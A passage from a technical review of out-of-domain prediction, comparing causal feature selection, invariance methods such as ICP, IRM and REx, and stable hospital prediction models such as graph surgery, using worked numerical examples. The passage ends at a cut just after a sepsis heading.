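IRM and VREx did much worse than the ordinary neural network even in-domain, so they hadn't learned the training data properly. Their low scores therefore don't show that learning invariant relationships is a bad strategy. The hyperparameter search limited VREx to three passes through the data. When Reddy and colleagues later tuned some of the methods on five tasks, IRM's in-domain accuracy on diabetes averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. Always predicting "no diabetes" would be right more than 80% of the time.

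To connect the experiments to the theory, they report a "sign consistency" score for each term of the decomposition. The formula in the appendix counts how often a term moves in the helpful direction when the model gets more features. The main text describes the score as counting how often this happens when accuracy improves, but the formula doesn't include accuracy. XGBoost's score of 0.89 for Y|X-shift therefore doesn't show that a smaller shift went with better predictions.

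### Estimates that exceed their maximum

Reddy and colleagues estimated the shifts in each dataset directly. Their estimate of I(Y; E | X) is between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the eight tasks, and 0.37 for ASSISTments. But a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so learning the domain can't remove 2 bits.

The other estimates imply much lower values, because

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

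For income, this gives 0.075 + 0.168 − 0.147 = 0.096, but the reported value is 2.059. The eight implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42.

These aren't reliable either, since the estimates they come from may also be too high. In the diabetes task, the accuracies suggest that about 12.5% of white respondents and 17.5% of the others have the disease. Knowing which group someone belongs to would then provide about 0.004 bits about the outcome, but Reddy and colleagues report 0.048. They tested whether their estimates differ from zero, using ten random subsets of each dataset. However, an estimator that is always too high by the same amount would give estimates that differ from zero even if there were no shift.

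### Whether the shifts reveal confounding

Even if better estimates confirmed shifts in P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), they wouldn't establish hidden confounding, which Reddy and colleagues take this combination to indicate. The first version of the worked example can produce all four shifts without it. Suppose only X is recorded, and the means of X and U both rise by 1 in the new domain for unrelated reasons. P(X) and P(Y) change, the average of Y at a given X rises by 1, and the average of X at a given Y rises by a third. U is a missing cause here, but it doesn't confound anything in the data.

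Reddy and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o to name possible hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions are plausible, and for food stamps they include local economic conditions and state assistance policies. But GPT-4o named confounders because it was instructed to, so its answers aren't evidence that those confounders matter in the data.

Confounding should leave a more specific trace. If one hidden variable affects both X and Y, their apparent mechanisms should tend to change in the same domains. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* starts from changes in the distribution of each variable given its causes. Checking whether these changes coincide requires data from many domains, so a single comparison between old and new data is not enough.

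The same group has since applied the confounding explanation to boosting, which XGBoost uses. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that boosting implicitly divides the data into environments that are robust to shifts in hidden confounders, then predicts well within each. The paper also lists more ordinary reasons for boosting's success, such as lower variance and better handling of missing variables. Any of these could explain XGBoost's lead in the table.

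### When a proxy makes the shift worse

The theory's most relevant claim for choosing features is that informative non-causal features reduce Y|X-shift. An informative non-causal feature is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome, but still helps to predict it within a domain, given the other features. The claim is correct in the worked example, where W halves the shift. It is false in general, and the published proof relies on the statement that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information.

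Adding a proxy can instead create a Y|X-shift, even if only the proxy's measurement changes between domains. Suppose U has mean 0 everywhere, but measurements of W are 2 higher in the new domain. With X as the only feature, there is no Y|X-shift. Once W is added, people with X = 0 and W = 2 have an average Y of 1 in the old domain and 0 in the new one.

In Reddy and colleagues' causal graph, the domain affects the data only through the hidden cause U, so a shift cannot change how the proxies depend on U. In their simulations, they train on domains where U has mean −2 or 2, test on domains where it has mean 0 or 4, and add up to 20 proxies. The error falls as the number of proxies rises, but the proxies depend on U in the same way in every domain.

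A proxy can also increase the shift when its measurement is perfectly stable. Suppose there are four hidden types of people, two in each domain and equally common there:

| Hidden type | Domain | Proxy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Old | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Old | No | No |
| 3 | New | No | Yes |
| 4 | New | Yes | No |

Half the people in each domain have the outcome, so there is no shift if the proxy is left out. When it is included, everyone with a "yes" on the proxy has the outcome in the old domain, and no one with a "yes" has it in the new one. The proxy depends only on the hidden type, but it has the same value for types 1 and 4.

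The example is extreme, but it shows that the claim needs conditions on both the proxy and the hidden cause. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Reddy and colleagues changed their claim from "show that" such features can help to "explain why" they can. In their conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, they still state the inequality without a condition on how the proxy is measured.

### Methods that adjust for a shifted cause

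Other researchers use proxies more deliberately. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that assume "latent shift". Under this assumption, only the distribution of U differs between domains, while the features X, the proxy W and the outcome depend on U in the same way everywhere. If some technical conditions also hold, there is a "bridge function" h(X, W) that gives the correct prediction in every domain when averaged over W among people with the same X.

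In the first version of the worked example, the bridge function is h = X + W. A developer collects W in the new domain, without any outcomes, finds that it averages m, and predicts X + m. The error is 2 however far U has shifted. But if a change in how W is measured moved its average by d, the same procedure gives an error of 2 + d². When d = 2, the error is 6, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary predictor X + W/2. The bridge method removes all the error added by a shift in U because it treats any change in the average of W as a change in U, and this also makes it more vulnerable to a change in how W is measured.

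Rahiminasab and colleagues extend the approach to proxies that can't tell some values of U apart. Their example is an expert who inspects drones from several manufacturers and gives some drones of different quality the same rating. They prove that the right predictor for a new manufacturer can still be determined if the training domains mix the distinguishable groups in sufficiently different proportions. The proof also requires, among other conditions, that the differences in U that matter for the outcome show up between these groups. They acknowledge that this condition can't be tested directly. The four-type example violates it, because types 1 and 4 look the same but have opposite outcomes.

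Zuo and Wang instead try to detect when a proxy has stopped working. Their method uses many training domains to learn which variances, correlations and other summaries of the features indicate a reliable proxy. In a new domain, it computes these summaries without outcome data and uses them to choose features. In the worked example, adding new noise with variance 4 to W raises W's variance from 2 to 6, while a shift in the mean of U leaves it at 2. The method can therefore drop W when the noise is added and keep it when the mean of U shifts. It did better than fixed feature sets in simulations and two applications, although the gains on census income data were small. It also needs training domains in which some proxies have already failed.

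Zuo and Wang show that no summary of the features is enough if a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in the proxy look the same but require different features. In the worked example, if W averages 2 in the new domain, either U or the measurement of W has risen by 2, and X and W have the same joint distribution in both cases. The predictor that uses W has an error of 2.5 in both cases. Without W, the error is 6 if U rose and 2 if the measurement changed.

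A few outcomes from the new domain would be enough to tell which change has occurred. The average of Y − X is 2 if U has risen and 0 if only the measurement has changed. With 20 people, the standard error of that average is about 0.3.

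## Finding the causal features: expert lists, discovery algorithms and invariance training

A list of causal features can leave out important causes even when the data include them. For the income task, Nastl and Hardt's strict causal list contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It omits education, occupation and working hours because income may also affect them. For example, tuition costs money, and someone with investment income may choose to work less. But all three omitted features are surely among the main causes of income, so the performance of a model without them is weak evidence of how the true causes would perform.

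If the poor results come from choosing the wrong features, a better selection method should find a set that predicts better in new domains than the full set does. Researchers can ask experts to name the causes, infer them from data, or train a model with a penalty on relationships that differ between domains.

### Expert lists

Experts can use knowledge that isn't in the data, such as the fact that most people leave school long before they develop diabetes. But nobody knows the true causal graph for any of the sixteen tasks, so nobody can calculate how many expert labels are wrong.

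Some labels do look doubtful. The outcome in the diabetes task is a diagnosis, not the disease itself. Nastl and Hardt labeled health insurance an effect of diabetes because the cost of treatment encourages people to get insured. But uninsured people tend to see doctors less often, and someone who never has a blood test won't be diagnosed, so insurance is probably also a cause of the recorded outcome. The same goes for the time since a person's last cholesterol check, also labeled an effect. If these two features are partly causes, adding the "anti-causal" features may have improved the diabetes models partly by adding causes.

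A language model could draw up lists like these in minutes. But it would have learned from much the same medical and social research that Nastl and Hardt consulted, so its agreement with them would be weak evidence that a label is right. The relevant test for any list is whether a model restricted to its features predicts better in new domains, and models restricted to Nastl and Hardt's lists did not.

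### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP), a method that uses the stability of causal relationships to find causes. ICP needs data from at least two domains, but the user doesn't have to know what differs between them.

1. Take a subset of the features and fit one regression of the outcome on it, using the data from all domains.
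2. Compare the residuals (outcome minus prediction) across domains. Reject the subset if their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Do the same for every other subset, including the empty one.
4. Return the features that appear in every accepted subset.

The last step gives ICP its guarantee. If the true parents have the same relationship with the outcome in every domain, a test at the 5% level accepts the set of true parents at least 95% of the time. Whenever it does, every feature that ICP returns belongs to that set. ICP therefore returns a false cause at most 5% of the time, but it may miss some or all of the causes.

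The earlier example with one cause and one effect, where Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + n, shows when this happens. For simplicity, we fit each regression in the old domain and apply it in the new one. The table gives the average residual in the new domain. The shifts don't change the variance of the residuals, so ICP accepts a subset if its average residual is zero.

| Features in the regression | X1 rises by 2 | Mechanism of X2 shifts by 2 | X1 rises by 2, and Y rises by 1 more than X1 explains |
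| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.67 | −1.33 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **ICP returns** | X1 | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first case, ICP accepts {X1} and {X1, X2}, and the only feature they share, X1, is the true cause. In the second, only the effect has changed, which is the kind of shift that the theorem favouring causal features applies to. But ICP can't identify the cause here, because the outcome has the same distribution in both domains. ICP therefore accepts the empty set, which shares no features with any other set.

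In the third case, ICP rejects every subset. The extra rise in Y could come from a change in the outcome's mechanism or from a hidden parent that is more common in the new domain, and the table would be the same either way.

ICP can also return a wrong answer when its assumption fails. If the mechanism of X2 also shifts by 1 in the third case, the residual for {X1, X2} averages zero. ICP then accepts only this subset, so it returns the effect along with the cause.

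Peters and colleagues describe a version of ICP that allows for hidden confounders and keeps the guarantee, though it is much harder to compute. It requires the confounders to have the same distribution in every domain, so it wouldn't help if a hidden confounder such as childhood poverty were more common in one state than another. They also show that ICP can identify all the parents in a linear model if, for example, there is a separate intervention on each feature. Biologists can come close to meeting this condition by switching off genes one at a time, but surveys of different American regions don't provide such interventions.

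### PC and FCI

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, looks for patterns of independence within one dataset, so it doesn't need several domains. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others. Next, it looks for variables A, B and C where A and B are each linked to C but not to each other. If A and B are independent without conditioning on C, both links must point into C. PC then directs any remaining link that would create a cycle or another such pattern if it pointed the other way.

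The PC algorithm often has to leave a link undirected. If education affects diabetes and diabetes affects blood pressure, then education and blood pressure are independent given diabetes, but the same would be true if both arrows pointed the other way. A second cause of diabetes, unrelated to education, would settle the direction. Smoking can't do this if it is related to education, as it usually is. PC can therefore find a link to the outcome without identifying any of the outcome's parents.

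PC assumes that variables are independent whenever the graph implies it (the causal Markov assumption) and that there are no other independences (faithfulness). Faithfulness can fail if two effects cancel out. For example, smoking may raise the risk of diabetes directly and lower it by reducing weight. If these effects were equally strong, PC would delete a real link. PC also assumes that the graph has no cycles and that there are no hidden confounders. FCI (fast causal inference) generalizes PC to allow for hidden variables and selection into the sample, but as a result it can establish fewer arrows.

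### What the algorithms found

Nastl and Hardt ran ICP on the six tasks with enough training domains and a manageable number of features, and PC and FCI on fourteen. ICP returned parents in one task, PC in four and FCI in one.

| Task | Algorithm | Returned as causes | Expert label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food stamps | PC | Presence and age of children | Arguably causal |
| | | Public health coverage | Neither cause nor effect |
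| Income | PC | Age | Causal |
| | | Working hours, occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Insurance through an employer or union | Neither cause nor effect |
| Unemployment | PC | Occupation | Arguably causal |
| | | Worked last week | Effect |
| Unemployment | ICP | Relationship to head of household | Neither cause nor effect |
| | | Worked last week | Effect |
| Diabetes | PC and FCI | High blood pressure | Effect |

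Nastl and Hardt write that the PC algorithm identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, but the variable code in their results refers to having worked last week. They classify both variables as effects.

Of the nine features PC returned across four tasks, only age is in the strict causal set. Both PC and FCI returned high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although the medical evidence suggests that it is an effect. Nastl and Hardt's data preparation may partly explain these results. They sorted continuous variables into five categories because standard independence tests need all the variables to be of one type. Two variables that are independent among people of the same age may still be related among people in the same broad age group. PC would then keep a link that it should remove, and could direct other arrows wrongly as a result.

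On food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission, ICP found no subset of features with a stable relationship to the outcome. On voting, it returned no causal predictors. If ICP is right about the first four tasks, even a perfect expert couldn't have listed features that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because either a direct cause of the outcome is missing from the data or the outcome's mechanism differs between domains.

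But ICP tests whether a relationship is exactly the same everywhere, and with this much data it can detect trivial differences. For income, Nastl and Hardt ran the algorithms on about 121,000 people. If they were spread evenly over the eight training regions, a difference of about one percentage point in one region's average residual would be enough for ICP to reject a subset of features. A relationship that varies this little could still be very useful in New England. ICP may also reject the true parents if the regression has the wrong shape. The rejections therefore suggest that ICP's assumptions fail, but not that they fail badly.

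The training domains for unemployment are levels of education, and unemployment rates differ between them even among otherwise similar people. But having worked last week rules out unemployment at any level of education, so subsets with this feature are more likely to pass ICP's test, which probably explains its answer.

The algorithms didn't improve predictions either. The arguably causal features did better than the algorithm's choice on every task where the algorithms returned any features. Nastl and Hardt also tried newer methods based on score matching, but these would have needed 2.88 tebibytes of memory for the income data, so they used samples of 1,000 people for three tasks. One method failed to run. The other returned being born in South Dakota as a cause of unemployment, and no other causes across the three tasks.

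### A faster search for invariant rules

Another difficulty for ICP is that the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so the 23 features in the income task have about eight million subsets. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, avoid searching them all by assuming that the outcome depends on a short list of yes-or-no rules that must all hold, apart from random noise. Their algorithm adds one rule at a time. Failing a rule settles a person's prediction, and the algorithm adds a rule only if the outcome is equally common in every domain among the people who fail it. It stops when the outcome is equally common in every domain among the people who pass every rule so far.

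In a simulation with two causes, one effect and some irrelevant features, ICP found exactly the right causes at least 96% of the time when there were up to five irrelevant features, 9% of the time with six, and never with seven. Godon and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of statistical power. ICP keeps only the features shared by every subset its test accepts, so few may remain when the test fails to reject wrong subsets. Godon and colleagues' own method found the right causes 94% of the time with 200 irrelevant features, but the simulated outcome followed exactly the kind of rule that the method assumes.

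They also tested the algorithm with invariance tests on five TableShift tasks and the task on health care use, using the labels from the sixteen-task study to judge which features were causal. It picked more causal features than the same algorithm without the tests on four of the six tasks. Its error was the same for food stamps, at 19%, and three to eight percentage points higher on the other five tasks. For example, the error rose from 27% to 32% for income and from 38% to 46% for hospital readmission.

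Godon and colleagues split the data at random, so the training and test halves both include people from every domain, and these errors measure in-domain performance. This setup should favour ordinary training, which can use any relationship that holds in the pooled data. The experiment shows that invariance tests can steer a model towards features that experts consider causal, and that this lowers accuracy when the domains don't change, but it doesn't show whether the model would do better in a new domain.

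### IRM and REx

Invariance training lets a model combine the features into a new representation instead of choosing among columns, and penalizes the model if the representation relates to the outcome differently in different domains. This is useful for images, where no single pixel is a cause.

IRM looks for a representation Φ and a predictor w that solve

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rₑ(·∘Φ) in every domain e

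where Rₑ is the average error in domain e. The constraint says that nobody could improve the predictions for one domain by refitting w on that domain alone. Since this is hard to solve exactly, the usual version of IRM adds a penalty for how much each domain would gain from a small rescaling of the predictions.

Risk extrapolation (REx), in its common form VREx, instead minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(Rₑ)

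The second term is the variance of the error across domains, and β sets its weight. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, treat IRM and VREx as two ways to make the outcome's distribution given the representation the same in every domain.

Equal errors are a poor sign of this condition if the outcome is harder to predict in some domains than in others. Suppose the noise e in the example has variance 1 in one domain and 3 in another. The causal predictor X1 then has mean squared errors of 1 and 3, and REx penalizes it for the difference. A model can reduce this penalty just by predicting worse in the first domain.

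IRM has problems of its own. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) identified major cases in which it fails. One way for it to fail is to have too few training domains. Suppose the outcome has two effects, X2 = Y + n and X3 = Y + n′, with independent noise of variance 1. In the second training domain, X2 is 1 higher and X3 is 2 higher. Neither effect is stable, but in the combination

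2X2 − X3 = Y + 2n − n′

the two shifts cancel, so its relationship with the outcome is the same in both domains. Using it together with X1 lowers the error from 1 to 0.83. IRM therefore prefers this predictor to the causal one. If only X2 shifts in a third domain, by d, the error becomes 0.83 + d²/9, which is worse than the causal predictor's once d exceeds 1.22.

A third training domain would expose this combination if the two effects shifted in different proportions there. In general, if k effects can shift independently, ruling out every such combination takes at least k + 1 domains. The income task has eight training regions, enough for at most seven effects, but a dataset with thousands of columns could need thousands of domains.

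Kaur and colleagues make a different objection, which concerns features that are related to the label but don't cause it, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. If the label influences the colour, a good representation should be independent of colour among digits with the same label. If a common cause links the two, the representation should be independent of colour overall. They prove that no single condition of this type is right for every dataset, so a method that always enforces the same one must fail on some of them. Their method, CACM, chooses the condition from information about how each attribute relates to the label. The table shows accuracy on unseen domains, in percent.

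| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

Ordinary training does badly here because it relies on colour, whose link to the label changes in the new domain. IRM does 19 points better when only colour shifts, but random guessing would also score 50%, so IRM may have learned to ignore colour without learning much about the digits' shapes. CACM does much better because someone tells it which attributes matter and how they relate to the label. This information is less than a full causal graph, but it is causal knowledge that the algorithm didn't get from the data.

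Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx and three related methods on the tabular tasks. None of the five did better than standard models with the arguably causal features on any of the eight tasks with enough training domains. Most results fell between those of the strict and the arguably causal sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a representation similar to the expert lists, or may just predict poorly. IRM and VREx had very low in-domain accuracy in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, which makes the second explanation more likely, at least for those two. One could check by shuffling a known effect of the target, such as food assistance in the poverty data. If a method has learned to rely on causes, its predictions should hardly change.

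### From DomainBed to later benchmarks

These results match findings that go back to 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for generalizing to new domains, including IRM and REx, on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. When they tuned every method with equal care, none was systematically better than ordinary training. TableShift extended the comparison to tabular data in 2023, with a similar result.

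Other successors to DomainBed separated different types of shift. Kaur and colleagues report that two 2022 comparisons, one by Wiles and colleagues and one by Ye and colleagues, found that methods which do well on one type often fail on another. An average over many datasets can therefore hide the fact that a method works well on some types of shift. But knowing that a method does so helps a developer only if they can tell in advance which type they will face.

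### Could a better choice of features reverse the result?

If causal features did worse only because the wrong features were chosen, each dataset would have to contain some untested set of features that does better in the new domain than the full set. The 500 random subsets per task are some evidence against this. If each feature had an even chance of inclusion, about 60 of the 500 subsets for income, and about 60 for unemployment, contained none of the task's three labeled effects. For diabetes, which has six labeled effects, about eight subsets contained none of them. None of these subsets significantly beat the full set.

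A random subset also lacks about half of the other features, and this loss could hide a benefit from dropping the effects. The arguably causal sets have less of this problem. For income, the set has 15 of the 23 features, including education, occupation and working hours, and none of the three labeled effects. If those effects did serious harm in New England, this set should have predicted better there than the full set.

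Mistaking causes for effects, or effects for causes, also tends to give the full set an advantage, because leaving out a real cause lowers accuracy everywhere, while including an effect lowers it only where the effect's mechanism has changed a lot. Someone unsure whether health insurance is a cause or an effect of a diabetes diagnosis therefore has a reason to keep it, unless they expect the rules on insurance to be very different in the new domain.

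The strict lists probably owe much of their poor performance to omitting real causes, and XGBoost results from Reddy and colleagues suggest that with better lists, causal features can perform nearly as well as the full set. Outside ASSISTments, where the harmful column was itself a cause, no list, algorithm or training penalty has made causal features outperform the full set on these tasks.

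## Hospital prediction models built to ignore unstable relationships

A developer who can't list the causes of an outcome may still know what is likely to change. Hospitals differ, for example, in whom they treat, which tests they order and how they record the results. Some researchers therefore build models that ignore the relationships they expect to change and use all the others, including those between the outcome and its effects. A case from the 1990s shows why hospitals might want such models.

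### Asthma and pneumonia

Cooper and colleagues (1997) evaluated models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later described a problem with one method, which produced readable rules and had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective.

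The following invented death rates show why this is dangerous. Hospital A gives intensive care to 90% of its asthma patients, and Hospital B to 10%. Both give it to 10% of their other patients.

| Patients | Intensive care | Ordinary care | All in Hospital A | All in Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With asthma | 6% | 20% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Without asthma | 5% | 12% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

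A model trained in Hospital A estimates a 7.4% risk of death for asthma patients in Hospital B, where 18.6% of them die. Using the model could also make Hospital A more like Hospital B. If doctors in Hospital A sent home patients the model rated low-risk, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

Using only causes would not have prevented the mistake, because asthma is a cause of death from pneumonia and a causal-feature predictor would keep it. The data lack another cause, the treatment each patient received, so the theorem's first assumption fails. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw the case as a graph in which asthma affects admission to intensive care, and mark that arrow as unstable. They point out that a model that also used whether a patient was in intensive care as an input would be stable.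 In the table, the death rates for each type of care are the same in both hospitals.

A doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have that information yet, because the patient hasn't received any treatment. The doctor needs to know the risk under ordinary care, which is 20% with asthma and 12% without. This risk is harder to estimate from real records, because doctors tend to send sicker patients to intensive care and the records may not show everything the doctors noticed.

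The project's neural network was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one dataset. (AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers decided not to use the network on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

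Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but an expert can see the asthma curve and delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, and they suspected the same explanation. Removing the asthma column and retraining might not be enough, because these other columns could partly stand in for it.

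AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. If they do so everywhere, part of their lower risk would carry over to other hospitals, and deleting the asthma curve would remove useful information from the model. Forcing the model's predictions to be unrelated to asthma would cause a similar loss. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* makes this point about health data in general, where the variables such methods try to neutralize often affect the outcome.

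### A new record system at one hospital

Changes in how hospitals record data can harm a model's predictions as much as changes in treatment can. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) studied MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive care patients at a hospital in Boston. The public version hides the year of each stay, but they got permission to use that information. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 stays to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years.

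In 2008, the hospital replaced its record system, and the code for every measurement changed. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to 220045. After the change, a model that treats each code as a separate feature has no data in its old heart-rate column and was not trained on the new one. Nestor and colleagues compared this raw version of the data with one in which experts had grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts. The table gives each model's average AUC over the test years and the largest drop from the first test year to any later one.

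| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, grouped | Largest drop, raw codes | Largest drop, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

On a second task, predicting hospital stays longer than three days, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods helped less. Compressing the raw columns into fewer dimensions made predictions worse, and automatically grouping the codes by their descriptions helped only some models.

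Mixing all the years together before splitting the data would hide most of this problem. With raw codes, the random forest's AUC was 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped codes, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

Choosing causal features would not have helped here. A patient's heart rate is presumably as relevant to survival under one system as under the other, but a predictor limited to the best causes would still have lost its heart-rate column in 2008. The training data were insufficient under the theorem's assumptions, because the new records contained combinations of filled and empty columns that the models had rarely or never seen. The solution was to make the columns mean the same thing every year. Models that used all of them then lost fairly little accuracy over a decade, although someone would have to build a new grouping for each new record system.

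### Keeping the symptom and dropping the policy

Grouping can't correct a change in what doctors do. For that, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, propose a method they call graph surgery. In their example, a model has to diagnose lung cancer from whether a patient has chest pain and whether they take aspirin. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, but the data don't record who smokes. The graph is:

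- smoking → lung cancer → chest pain
- smoking → aspirin → chest pain

Cancer and aspirin should affect pain in the same way everywhere, but hospitals may have different policies on prescribing aspirin. A model that predicts cancer from pain and aspirin use will learn that people on aspirin are more likely to have cancer, because they are more likely to smoke. That association is wrong in a hospital with a different policy.

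Dropping features doesn't solve the problem. If the model drops aspirin and keeps chest pain, its predictions still depend on the policy, because aspirin affects who has pain. The only stable set of features is the empty one. A parents-only predictor has no features either, because the only parent of lung cancer in the graph is smoking, which the model can't use. Graph surgery instead works as follows.

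1. Draw the graph, including important variables that the data lack.
2. Mark the mechanisms that may differ between hospitals. Here, that is how doctors prescribe aspirin.
3. Write the joint distribution as a product with one factor for each mechanism, and delete the factors for the marked ones.
4. Check that the training data determine what remains, and compute the probability of the outcome from it.

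With T for lung cancer, C for chest pain and A for aspirin, the result is

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The notation do(A) means that the model treats aspirin as if someone had assigned it without regard to smoking. The formula combines the overall rate of lung cancer with how often people with and without it have chest pain, depending on whether they take aspirin. Chest pain is an effect of lung cancer, the outcome, so this stable predictor relies on an anti-causal feature.

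To put invented numbers on the example, suppose half of the patients smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of the others have lung cancer. The training hospital prescribes aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of the others. Without aspirin, 80% of people with cancer and 20% of people without it have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. The models then estimate these risks of cancer:

| Patient | All-features model | Stable model |
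| --- | --- | --- |
| Pain, takes aspirin | 58% | 50% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 39% | 50% |
| No pain, takes aspirin | 19% | 14% |
| No pain, no aspirin | 4% | 6% |

The stable model still uses aspirin, but only to interpret the symptom. A lack of pain is less reassuring in someone on aspirin, because the drug may be hiding the pain.

The next table compares the models under four policies. The error is again the average squared difference, here between the estimated probability of cancer and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer), which is called the Brier score.

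| Who gets aspirin in the new hospital | All features | Stable model | No features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of smokers, 20% of others (as in training) | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| 50% of both | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 20% of smokers, 80% of others | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.160 |
| Everyone | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.160 |

The stable model is slightly less accurate than the all-features model if the policy stays the same, and more accurate by a larger margin if the policy reverses. But the all-features model does much better than the predictor with no features under all of these policies, even the reversed one. If the only alternative were to remove every feature with an unstable relationship, it would be better to keep all the features. This may partly explain why restricting models to causes did so badly in the sixteen-task comparison, where many of the discarded columns probably contained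 some stable information too.

Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a linear version of this graph with ten training environments. Ordinary regression was best near the training environments, but its error grew quickly as the prescribing policy moved away from them, while graph surgery's error barely changed. The method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which looks for an invariant set of features, could only predict the average, so it was stable but less accurate than surgery. Subbaswamy and colleagues also proved that graph surgery succeeds whenever dropping features does, and in some cases where dropping features fails.

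The method can also handle a change in how common the disease is by deleting P(T) as well and predicting from P(C | T, A) alone. But this amounts to assuming that half of the patients have cancer. In the invented example, the estimated risk for anyone with chest pain rises to 80%, and the error in the training hospital is 0.187, worse than the 0.160 from giving every patient the average risk of 20%. A hospital that knows its own rate of lung cancer should put it back into the formula.

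### Checking stability with a graph

Under the general rule in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2022; the final version of their 2019 preprint), a model that predicts Y from features Z is stable if the mechanism that produces Y doesn't change and no active path from Z to Y contains an unstable arrow.

A path is active if information can travel along it. Including a variable from the middle of a path in the model usually blocks the path. In the example, the path from aspirin through smoking to lung cancer is active only because nobody recorded smoking. If the records included it, a model with all three features would be stable, and the hospital wouldn't need graph surgery. But if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is blocked unless the model includes that variable or one of its effects.

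Subbaswamy and colleagues use the same framework to sort stable methods into three levels by how precisely they can remove unstable arrows.

| Level | How the method removes an unstable arrow | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | It leaves out features until no active path contains the arrow | Ordinary training data, if a stable set of features exists |
| 2 | It treats the changing variable as if someone had set it from outside, which cuts every arrow into that variable | Training data that determine the effect of such an intervention |
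| 3 | It cuts or replaces a single arrow | Usually also assumptions about the form of the mechanisms |

Graph surgery is a level 2 method. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) describes a level 3 method, for linear mechanisms, that removes one feature's influence on another. If a drug lowers a patient's temperature by one degree, the model can add that degree back for patients who took it, then use the corrected temperature without using the doctor's decision to prescribe.

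Each level can express everything the levels below it can, so a higher level can keep more of the stable information, but the data may not be enough to estimate it. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, for bounded measures of error, some level 3 predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error, and that a level 2 predictor generally doesn't. In the aspirin example, though, the level 2 predictor does. Its estimates are exactly right in the hospital where everyone takes aspirin, so its error of 0.143 there is the lowest any model can achieve, and its error is no higher under any other policy.

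### Predicting sepsis when test orders change

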